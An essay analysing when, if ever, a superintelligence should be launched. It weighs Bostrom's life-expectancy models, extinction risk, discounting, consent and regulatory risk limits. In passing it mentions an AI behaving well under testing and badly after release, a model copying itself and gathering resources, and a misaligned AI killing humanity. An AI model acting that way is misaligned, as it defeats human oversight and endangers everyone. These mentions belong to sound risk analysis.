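Bostrom's models give everyone the same constant chance of dying each year, which makes the equations easier to solve but overstates how many people would die during a delay. A death rate of 2.5 per cent among eight billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year, or nearly 550,000 a day. The actual number, as Bostrom says, is about 170,000 a day, or about 0.8 per cent of the population a year.

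The difference arises because most people are fairly young and will die several decades from now, whereas a constant rate puts too many of those deaths in the first few years. With the actual death rate, the simplified rule gives a launch risk of about 7 per cent instead of 20 and, if the risk starts at 50 per cent, a wait of about 18 years instead of nine. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best date in this example lies between these two results. A more realistic pattern of deaths would lengthen many of the waits in Bostrom's tables, though people would still not wait until the risk was close to zero.

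### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after the launch may be better as well as longer, and each extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table shows how these change the example in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The last column gives the break-even risk for launching immediately rather than never, derived from his formulas.

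| What the model counts | Wait | Risk at launch | Break-even risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 97% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% | 44% |
| Discounting, and life after the launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% | 72% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 20.6% | 61% |

Discounting greatly affects the choice between now and never. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of expected life have a present value of about 33 years, and the 40 years that people would have anyway have a present value of about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. Discounting has much less effect on how long to wait, because with steady safety progress the main question is still whether another year of research saves more people than it loses.

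If life after the launch were much better, people would want to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person facing a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should wait more than three years, because the delay improves their chance of reaching it. A large difference in quality can also reverse the effect of a higher discount rate. Raising the rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years if the launch makes life longer but no better. If the launch also makes life twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because more impatient people are less willing to postpone the improvement.

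Bostrom models risk aversion with the same type of formula as Jones, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption. His main value of γ is 0.26, which he takes from research in health economics. It implies that a person would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, as most people would, but would accept the gamble if the chance of dying were just under 40 per cent.

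Many people would find that reckless. Someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of death to double their remaining life has a γ of about 0.85. Without discounting, their break-even risk for 1,400 years is 42 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when γ is 0.26. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the overall picture. This is true for the values of γ he tries, but none is above 0.35.

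### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date varies from person to person. Under the simplified rule, with a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, an old man with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 50 per cent. A young woman with a 0.1 per cent chance should want to wait until the risk is about 1 per cent, or until a little after her own death rate starts to rise noticeably. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose and more to gain from a changed world.

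Bostrom argues that the case for an early launch is stronger if society gives priority to the worst off, a view known as prioritarianism, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for the odds of a safe launch to improve. He considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, which might prefer to wait. But people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, despite being younger.

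Who counts as worst off is open to dispute, however. Bostrom mostly judges this by how people would fare without superintelligence. But if a launch killed everyone, children would have had the shortest lives, so someone who gives priority to the people with the least life might especially want to avoid that outcome.

Bostrom also discusses what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would considerably delay the best launch date, because the young could lose most of a normal life and the old would have little to gain. He rejects it, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, not because they have lived long enough. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.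 The study is evidence against the claim that life after 70 has little value, but it is weaker evidence about the value of living to 900.

### A short pause before launch

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks progress will more likely speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists but has not yet been released. Researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities to help make it safe. After they solved the easiest problems, progress would slow again.

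One of his scenarios begins with a 50 per cent risk, five years before such a system exists:

1. The risk falls by 5 per cent a year during those five years, to about 39 per cent.
2. In the first 0.3 years after the system arrives, it falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year, to about 27 per cent.
3. Over the next year it falls by another quarter, to about 20 per cent.
4. Progress then returns to 5 per cent a year, and the model recommends launching.

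The best pause is therefore 1.3 years. Across his eight scenarios, it ranges from zero to just over six years, depending on the initial risk and the pace of research.

If developers could also bring the system's arrival forward, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the first five years and then pause for 1.3 years as before, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The system would launch five years earlier, but the risk of extinction would be about 26 per cent instead of 20.

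The strategy depends on being able to stop. In the models, the system can cause extinction only once someone launches it, so studying it beforehand is safe. Amodei's worry that an AI might behave well during tests and badly afterwards counts against both that assumption and the hoped-for burst of progress. A developer also needs enough of a lead to pause without being overtaken. Bostrom estimates that such leads are currently only a few months, so a company acting alone could not pause for the 1.3 years in the example.

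Bostrom likes the idea of the leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but might exempt the military or become permanent. An international ban would leave fewer places where work could continue, but enforcing it might require oppressive powers, and some countries might cheat. Progress in computer hardware during a long pause could make AI advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. He suggests that the United States and China might agree on a shorter suspension of large training runs, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

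Testing would help decide how long to wait. In one version of the model, nobody knows the system's true risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. A system with a 99 per cent risk would fail nearly every time. But one with a 10 per cent risk would pass 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk 80 per cent of the time, so a single pass is only weak evidence that a system has the lower risk. In the scenario with a five-year approach and 5 per cent progress, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another scenario, it leads to an earlier launch at a slightly higher risk, because a run of passes makes further delay look unnecessary.

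### Who lives and who dies

Bostrom's models, like Jones's, treat a risk of killing everyone as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of the population. One reader thought this undermined the whole argument. Almost everybody would condemn a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, and the reader considered a 97 per cent risk of extinction even worse. The same comparison applies to the later models, which sometimes recommend launching at risks of 20 or 30 per cent.

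Bostrom replied that deliberately killing randomly chosen people might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the two had the same results by some measure. He added that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, which many regard as bad in itself.

His first point is easier to accept when applied to a government that declines to ban AI than to a company that launches a system it believes may kill everyone. His second point gives the shared gamble an odd advantage, because a failed gamble makes people equal only by killing everyone. That equality does not help the people who would have died in the lottery.

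The average can also obscure unequal access to treatment. Bostrom's calculations assume that everybody who survives the launch gets the longer life. If only one survivor in ten received the treatment and the others lived for another 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77 per cent. At that level of risk, nine people in ten would face a 77 per cent chance of dying and gain no extra years if they survived.

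### Children and the survival of humanity

People also care about others. Bostrom accepts that an old woman might want to delay the launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait. But her grandchildren might want to hurry it for her sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Häggström objects that this calculation covers only people who are already alive and leaves out future generations, whom he also cares about. He doubts, too, that ordinary people think about their own lives in the way the models suppose. If you asked people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would reject even 1 per cent. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the models do not use people's stated preferences about extinction either.

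Defenders of the models could say that people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he objects to taking a high risk of killing everyone for their own good.

Bostrom agreed in discussion that people have preferences of this kind, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis. He thinks that because ethics is complicated, it is useful to isolate one part and see what follows. Some harsher readers compared the person-affecting view to that of a man who would kill others to prolong his own life. This charge of selfishness is unfair, because the view counts the interests of everyone alive equally.

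But the part that Bostrom leaves out can change the answer greatly, even if people care about it only a little. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, they could then wait about 20 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19, and life expectancy would still be about 819 years. A long additional wait reduces life expectancy relatively little in this model, so a modest concern for humanity's survival is enough to justify it.

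### If people do not live for 1,400 years

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary, would hardly change the best time to launch. If people could live for ever after a successful launch, the best time would be after 9.1 years instead of 9.4, at a risk of 19.2 per cent instead of 18.6.

A smaller gain in life expectancy would justify much less risk. Suppose superintelligence would raise life expectancy from 40 to 60 years without otherwise improving life. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once it reaches 6.4 per cent, which would take almost 20 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. The simplified rule gives 20 per cent, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes an enormous benefit.

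In the forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic accepts that an aligned superintelligence could quickly bring biological immortality, but discusses outcomes worse than extinction, such as the permanent victory of one's political enemies. Long life also makes such outcomes worse, since people might have to endure them for centuries.

Other readers asked why the paper doesn't mention preserving the brains of the dead so that later technology might revive them. If this worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it, so waiting would lead to far fewer permanent deaths. Bostrom answered that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks existing preservation methods have a decent chance of working, but almost nobody uses them.

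Bostrom also models what would happen if ordinary medicine cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. In the scenario where the recommended pause was 1.3 years, it lengthens to 6.3 years. The launch would no longer save anyone from ageing, but it is still worthwhile in the model because Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. The argument then depends on this assumption, for which he offers no evidence.

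### The paper as policy advice

Despite Bostrom's disclaimer about policy, Häggström dreads the thought of policymakers using the paper as a guide. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one about future generations for later, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second analysis is published.

Other readers expected people to quote the surgery analogy and the slogan about the harbour without the assumptions behind them. One complained that the abstract says developing superintelligence *is* like risky surgery, when it should have said this would follow if only existing people mattered. Bostrom pointed out that the title refers to "Existing People", and that philosophers routinely work out the consequences of views they do not fully share. He had previously done the same for the impersonal view, including in a 2003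 paper on why long delays could be worthwhile.

The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance in its second sentence, after the analogy. Readers of the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which noted the paper in February 2026, therefore saw that restriction in Bostrom's own words. Bostrom sounds more confident in the PDF, where he writes that it becomes "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version he writes "plausible", which better suits a result that depends on so many uncertain assumptions.

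### The case against delay

Some readers defended the paper more strongly than Bostrom did. One said that policy should usually benefit the billions of people alive today and soon to be born, without letting speculation about the next million years outweigh them. He or she thought supporters of a pause should admit that it would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. The reader also argued that most people put their own families first, citing falling birth rates and the lack of political debate about the distant future. Bostrom likewise observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

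The defenders are right that some people would die because of a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year. A successful launch might save some of them, but not all, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and deliver them to patients.

Even if AI could save everyone on the day of its launch, the deaths during a delay have to be weighed against the reduction in extinction risk that the delay achieves. In a population of eight billion, each percentage point of that risk means 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves more of the people alive today than would die waiting if it lowers the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 25 per cent, a year of safety research would have to reduce it only to 24.2 per cent. If the risk is already 2 per cent, the research would have to remove about two-fifths of it, which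 makes the defenders' case for launching much stronger.

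## What changes if future generations count

Bostrom's timing models count only people already alive. He had also planned to work out the best timing for humanity as a whole, but set this aside as work that "might never get done". The basic calculation is short and favours much more caution. In any year, a person is far more likely to die than humanity is to die out, so humanity loses less by waiting than a person does.

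### What delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost while space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, and a life lasts about a century, each second of delay in settling these stars means the loss of more than ten trillion lives. The figure rises to about 10²⁹ if computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds. Developing the necessary technology one second sooner would therefore seem to do more good than almost any charity.

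Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. Existential risk includes extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity can become.

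The figure is correct on his assumptions. If settled galaxies would support people for a billion years, an extra percentage point of probability is worth a delay of 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years. A longer future would justify a longer delay.

But this exchange rate assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the delay, so it is not a recommendation to wait that long. If other dangers carried an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, ten years of waiting would cancel the whole one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

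Writers now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase.

### A war that kills 99 per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second ends human history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction could cut off nearly all of humanity's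 possible history.

This view does not require adding up the happiness of future people. Parfit notes that someone who cares little about that total might still care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and might expect the greatest achievements to come later.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison, with 80 per cent of people killed instead of 99. They looked at respondents who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. In the British sample, only 23 per cent of this group thought that going from 80 to 100 per cent killed was worse than going from no deaths to 80 per cent. The share was 50 per cent among people who had read a reminder about the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent among those told that survivors' descendants would enjoy a future better than today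 in every conceivable way. The corresponding shares in an American sample were 19, 39 and 67 per cent.

Surveys can't settle whether Parfit is right, but in these results, the better people expect the future to be, the worse they think it would be to lose it. By that reasoning, the wonderful future that AI leaders promise would also make extinction a greater loss. It is a reason to accept the risk only if people cannot reach it more safely later.

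### The waiting rule for humanity

The simplified waiting rule for people alive today depends on the share of them who die each year. Replacing that share with λ, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, turns it into Binder's formula, in which k is the yearly rate of safety progress:

r = λ/(λ + k).

In Binder's example, λ is 0.1 per cent and the launch risk falls continuously at 10 per cent a year. Counting future generations as well as the living lowers the acceptable risk from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the wait before launch grows from about nine years to about 39.

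Binder chose these inputs only to illustrate the result. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 experts on extinction, whose median estimate was a 6 per cent chance of extinction this century, or about 0.06 per cent a year if spread evenly. That estimate covers all causes, apparently including AI, so a λ of 0.1 per cent may be too high.

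| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Yearly safety progress | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 10% | 0.6% | 44 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years |
| 2.5%, the death rate in Bostrom's models | 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 170 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None |

The interests of present and future people conflict over how long to wait before launching. In Binder's example, launching at once gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival. Waiting nine years raises this to about 79 per cent, and waiting 39 years raises it to about 95 per cent. But at today's rate, about 2.4 billion people would die of ordinary causes during those 39 years. In Bostrom's basic model, the longer wait would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive from about 909 years to about 550.

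Slow safety research raises the acceptable risk but does not necessarily justify launching early. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the acceptable level is 9 per cent, and a project that starts at 25 per cent should wait about a century for its risk to fall that far. Launching at 25 per cent is best only if λ is at least a third of k.

As Binder warned, people who care mainly about their own survival would gamble more than humanity should. The fourth row of the table shows the result for someone who cares only about their own survival and has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year.

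The model leaves out fates worse than extinction, and it assumes that a successful launch ends all danger and that every success is equally good. It still limits how long a delay can be justified. If an immediate launch had a 50 per cent chance of success, waiting more than about 700 years would not be justified even if it made the launch perfectly safe, because by then other dangers would have had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

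### Whether waiting is itself dangerous

Defenders of an early launch can reply that superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats. Bostrom suggests that it could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war, and he expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a related objection, that people could leave most other problems until they have an aligned superintelligence to solve them.

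The waiting rule already allows for this, since λ is the danger that superintelligence would remove. The reply changes the answer only if λ is large. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, a launch risk of 10 per cent is acceptable once λ reaches about 1.1 per cent a year. At that rate, causes other than AI would have about a two-in-three chance of destroying humanity within a century. A launch risk of 25 per cent requires a λ of 3.3 per cent, and destruction within a century would then be almost certain. Both of these century-long risks are far above the experts' 6 per cent.

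However, the danger could be much higher for a few years. Bostrom worries that AI systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons or help start a major war. During such a crisis, a 10 per cent risk might be worth taking. Anyone making this argument needs to explain why the danger is so high and why less risky measures would not reduce it.

A version of the reply from economics concerns growth in general. According to Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which we are advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy us but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Aschenbrenner built on Jones's point that people value safety more as they grow richer. Faster growth can therefore improve humanity's chance of long-term survival even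 if it makes the near future more dangerous.

For example, a dangerous period of 100 years with an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year carries a total risk of 9.5 per cent. If faster growth shortened the period to 50 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.15 per cent, the total would fall to 7.2 per cent. If growth instead doubled the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, the total would not fall.

This does little to justify a launch with a double-digit extinction risk. When the total danger from everything else is 9.5 per cent, taking a 10 per cent risk to escape it would lower humanity's chance of survival. Ordinary growth might also end the dangerous period without superintelligence, which would make waiting safer. According to Bostrom's summary, Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's AI model allows for both ordinary growth and safety progress during a pause.

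A permanent pause would be a more serious problem. Permanently giving up superintelligence could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2003 definition, even if nobody died, because it might drastically limit humanity's future. He now suggests that a pause could become permanent if leaders are usually neither very old nor very ill, since each new group may find its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

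If each year of waiting carried a 1 per cent chance of a permanent ban that was as bad as extinction, λ would rise from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. The acceptable launch risk would then be about 10 per cent. This could justify a risk at the bottom of the double-digit range, but not one of 25 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is also only an assumption, and a ban is less permanent than extinction because later generations can repeal it.

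### People who never exist

The blogger Nicholas Decker makes a more fundamental reply in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he describes extinction as just "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He argues that future generations lose nothing by not being born, because people who never exist experience nothing. Decker grants that the people who would live in a world without superintelligence would refuse the gamble if anyone could ask them. But the slightest change in the timing of a conception produces a different person, so he thinks there is no definite group of future people whose wishes could count.

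Parfit had noted the same fact, which he called the Non-Identity Problem. A society's choice of energy policy, for instance, affects who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a risky policy causes a disaster two centuries later, its victims would never have existed under the safer policy, so the risky one may not have been worse for them. Parfit still thought there must be a moral objection to choosing it. Some principles consider only whether an act is worse for someone, and Parfit (2017) called these "deeply mistaken". They imply that it would not be worse if there were no people at all, and that if everyone chose to have no children, nobody would have acted wrongly.

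Decker would presumably accept some of these implications, so Parfit has not refuted him. The impersonal view also has difficulties. If every additional worthwhile life makes the world better, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 1984 he admitted he had found no theory that avoided it without creating other problems.

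This reply gives the strongest support for accepting a double-digit risk, because it returns to models that count only the living. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view favours speed. But even on that view, the acceptable risk in the earlier example was 20 per cent with Bostrom's constant death rate and only about 7 per cent with the actual one. Decker compares a risky launch with stopping AI completely and doesn't consider waiting.

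Many people think that present people matter more but that future generations still count. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the long lives that people alive today could have and to humanity's survival. With the same inputs and a starting risk of 50 per cent, they should wait about 16 years and launch at a risk of just under 10 per cent. In this example, accepting a double-digit risk would require giving more weight to the living than to humanity's survival.

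Discounting future welfare has a similar effect. If life after the launch would be so good that the years before it hardly matter, a discount rate of 1 per cent works like an extra 1 per cent of background risk and raises the acceptable launch risk from 1 to about 10 per cent. A rate of 3 per cent raises it to about 24 per cent. This fits Jones's finding that people who care more about the distant future should accept less risk to gain wealth. But welfare a century from now counts for only 37 per cent as much as welfare today at the 1 per cent rate, and 5 per cent as much at the 3 per cent rate. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting.

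### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Critics also distrust expected-value calculations that involve trillions of possible lives. In 2013, Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He conservatively estimated that the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, and one hundred-millionth of that is 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the claim literally.

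An imagined future can always be made larger, so someone who follows the calculation wherever it leads could neglect everyone alive today for a minute chance of protecting a sufficiently large future. Ordinary people do not seem to reason this way. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning, the training did not raise the priority participants gave extinction relative to other problems. They may have been right to distrust the method, or may simply have kept their existing priorities.

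This objection is much weaker against caution about AI than against Bostrom's 2013 claim. A 10 or 25 per cent risk is not tiny, and the case for waiting does not require an astronomical future. If humanity's survival counted only ten times as much as the long lives of everyone now alive, the best choice with the same inputs would be to launch after about 32 years, at a risk of about 2 per cent. Capping the value of the future at a modest level therefore does not make a double-digit risk acceptable. The objection also applies to anyone who defends the gamble by pointing to the vast civilisation that superintelligence might build.

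David Thorstad challenges the size of the stakes in another way. As Riley Harris explains in *Summary*, Thorstad argues that efforts to reduce existential risk are worth more in a fairly safe world than in a very dangerous one, because a civilisation in constant danger cannot expect to last long. If humanity faced an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent every year, it would last another 1,000 years on average. The billion-year future in the earlier calculation requires the danger to fall almost to zero.

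If the danger never fell and superintelligence cured ageing, people now alive might live through several of humanity's remaining centuries. Future generations would then no longer outweigh them by an enormous factor, and the acceptable risk could be close to the 10 per cent in the mixed example. But a defender of the gamble who makes this argument cannot also claim that superintelligence would remove the other threats to humanity.

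### A future without humans

The calculations so far have given extinction a value of zero, as if nothing worthwhile would follow. But an AI that killed everyone might go on to create a civilisation of its own. Decker says that people who think AI matters for its own sake, because it has experiences, would favour building it. Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who welcome the replacement of humans by AI, though he does not count Bostrom among them. Bostrom's largest estimate in *Astronomical Waste* depends on simulated minds, so people who rely on it already accept that a valuable future need not be biological.

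Let f be the value of a future under such an AI, as a share of the value of a successful launch. A failed launch then loses only 1 − f of the future, and the acceptable extinction risk becomes

r/(1 − f).

If r is 1 per cent and the AI's future would be half as good as humanity's, the acceptable risk rises to 2 per cent. To justify a 10 per cent risk, the AI's future would have to be about 90 per cent as good, and to justify 25 per cent, about 96 per cent as good. Anyone defending risks that high would therefore need good reason to expect that an AI which had just killed everyone would create a future almost as good as the one it had prevented. Showing that AI systems might have experiences of some value would not be enough.

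## Risk imposed on people who were not asked

Some of the calculations so far give the gamble on superintelligence a good expected value. That may not be enough to justify it, because a few people would be making a decision that puts everyone at risk. The taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge asks his passengers first, but Häggström remarks that Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

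Asking people before putting them at risk matters even when the gamble is a good one. If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, the passengers would have saved five minutes but would still have a right to be furious. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will wrongs him even if the operation saves his life.

### Consent from eight billion people

The requirement of informed consent lets a single patient who is not an expert veto some treatments even when many physicians disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Bostrom's heart patient has that veto, but nobody can opt out when a company launches a superintelligence. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medicine typically deals with one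 patient at a time.

Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, explains why giving everyone the patient's veto would not work. If every person could forbid any project that affected them, no large project would go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Even if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, 8,000 people would veto it. But people without a veto bear a risk they cannot opt out of, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

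A surgeon knows who the patient is, but superintelligence would also affect small children and people not yet born, who cannot answer. A patient also accepts or refuses a treatment that somebody else has proposed. A yes-or-no question like that would not let people with a stake in AI change the proposal, though they might want to, for instance by waiting ten years or building something safer.

Häggström wants democratic consent in place of individual consent. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters know the subject well. He thinks people deserve such a choice even if nobody dies, because successful AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he goes further and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

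An American election could bind the leading AI companies, but it would give no say to the roughly 96 per cent of humanity who are not American. A worldwide vote would include them, but no existing institution could hold one. An agreement between governments is more realistic, though many governments do not answer to their people.

A majority can also impose a risk on a minority. If the world voted by 60 to 40 to accept a 10 per cent extinction risk, 3.2 billion people would face it against their will. The vote would still give their interests the same weight as everyone else's, which a company's board has no duty to do. Voters would also need to know how large the risk was, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

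### What each person could reasonably reject

Another way to respect individuals is to ask what objections each of them could make. According to contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections count one at a time, so many small ones cannot add up to outweigh a big one.

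Scanlon imagines a technician who has had an accident at a television station during a World Cup match and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there until the match ends. Scanlon would rescue him however large the audience, because no single viewer has as much to lose as the technician.

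By the same reasoning, billions of small gains in comfort could not justify exposing someone to a serious risk of death. This weakens the case for accepting an extinction risk for economic growth, at least in rich countries, where each person would gain little from growth. But a much longer life is a large gain for each person, and contractualism may permit taking the risk for that.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections by their prospects beforehand or by the outcomes. Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a week's illness but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Before the vaccination, the risk to each child is tiny and might be worth taking. Afterwards, one child has died, and no other child has gained anything comparable. Contractualists who judge by prospects would therefore allow the vaccine more readily than those who judge by outcomes.

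If contractualism is applied to people's prospects, it can favour an earlier launch than adding up everyone's interests would. Suppose the extinction risk is 20 per cent and waiting ten years would lower it to 7 per cent. With an immediate launch, everyone has an 80 per cent chance of living through a successful one. Waiting would raise that chance to 92 per cent for a young woman with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying each year, and lower it to 32 per cent for an old man with a 10 per cent chance. At today's death rate, waiting would raise the average person's chance to about 86 per cent, so adding up everyone's interests favours waiting. But the old man would lose 48 percentage points if humanity waited, while the young woman would lose only 12 if it did not, so someone who considered only the largest individual loss would launch immediately.

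A contractualist could still hold that her objection is stronger. If the launch fails, she loses most of a normal life because somebody has killed her, whereas the old man would die of old age if humanity waited.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), the legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that contractualism offers a workable alternative to adding up gains and losses across people. She argues that many contractualist principles do the same adding up under another name, and that the rest work only in a few odd cases and would forbid all action if applied to ordinary conduct. For example, somebody will eventually die on any busy road, and that person loses more than any one driver gains by using it. Contractualists who want to allow driving must therefore allow some small risks, and they need a way to decide how small.

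### The Trinity test

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had to decide how small a risk to humanity was small enough. Some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, but so much was at stake that three physicists examined the problem more closely. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable", as Häggström recounts. The bomb's first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. The report is dated 1946, so the people who approved the test cannot have relied on its final wording, though physicists had been studying the question since 1942.

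The best-known numerical limit comes from Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project. The novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She reported that calculations put the chance slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, later denied that there had ever been such a chance, so Compton's figure may not come from a real calculation.

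With about 2.3 billion people alive then, a three-in-a-million risk would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton accepted a risk because he feared Germany would build the bomb first, though he also wrote that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending humanity. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so that reason no longer applied.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said that further research was needed to characterise the risks fully. Unlike AI developers, the physicists could calculate whether burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. No comparable theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave.

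### Official limits for dangerous technology

Regulators set numerical limits or goals for the risks of nuclear plants, factories and aircraft.

| Regulator | Risk | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Prompt death of someone living near a nuclear plant from a reactor accident | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, or about one in two million a year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Serious damage to a reactor's core | About one in 10,000 a year for each reactor |
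| UK Health and Safety Executive | Death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard | One in 10,000 a year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | A single accident that kills 50 or more people | One in 5,000 a year |
| US and European aviation authorities | A failure that would destroy an airliner | About one in a billion per flight hour |

The British limit for workers is ten times higher, at one in 1,000 a year. Someone who takes a dangerous job has some choice and gets paid, whereas the factory's neighbours do not. So regulators already require more safety when people have not agreed to a risk. They also set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

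A 10 per cent extinction risk spread evenly over ten years gives each person about a 1 per cent chance of dying from it each year. That is about 100 times the British limit on risk to the public and 20,000 times the American goal for risk to people who live near a nuclear plant.

A defender of the gamble could reply that these are the wrong comparisons. Other power stations can replace a nuclear plant, but AI may be the only way to save people from ageing. Regulators do approve cancer drugs that would be far too dangerous for healthy people, but cancer patients decide for themselves whether to take them.

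Some people want to apply these industries' methods to AI. In *The promise of AI's power*, the consultancy JDA Solutions adopts aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose nuclear engineers' method of listing the ways a system could cause harm and estimating how likely each one is. They complain that AI developers often test selectively and do not write down their assumptions about which risks matter most.

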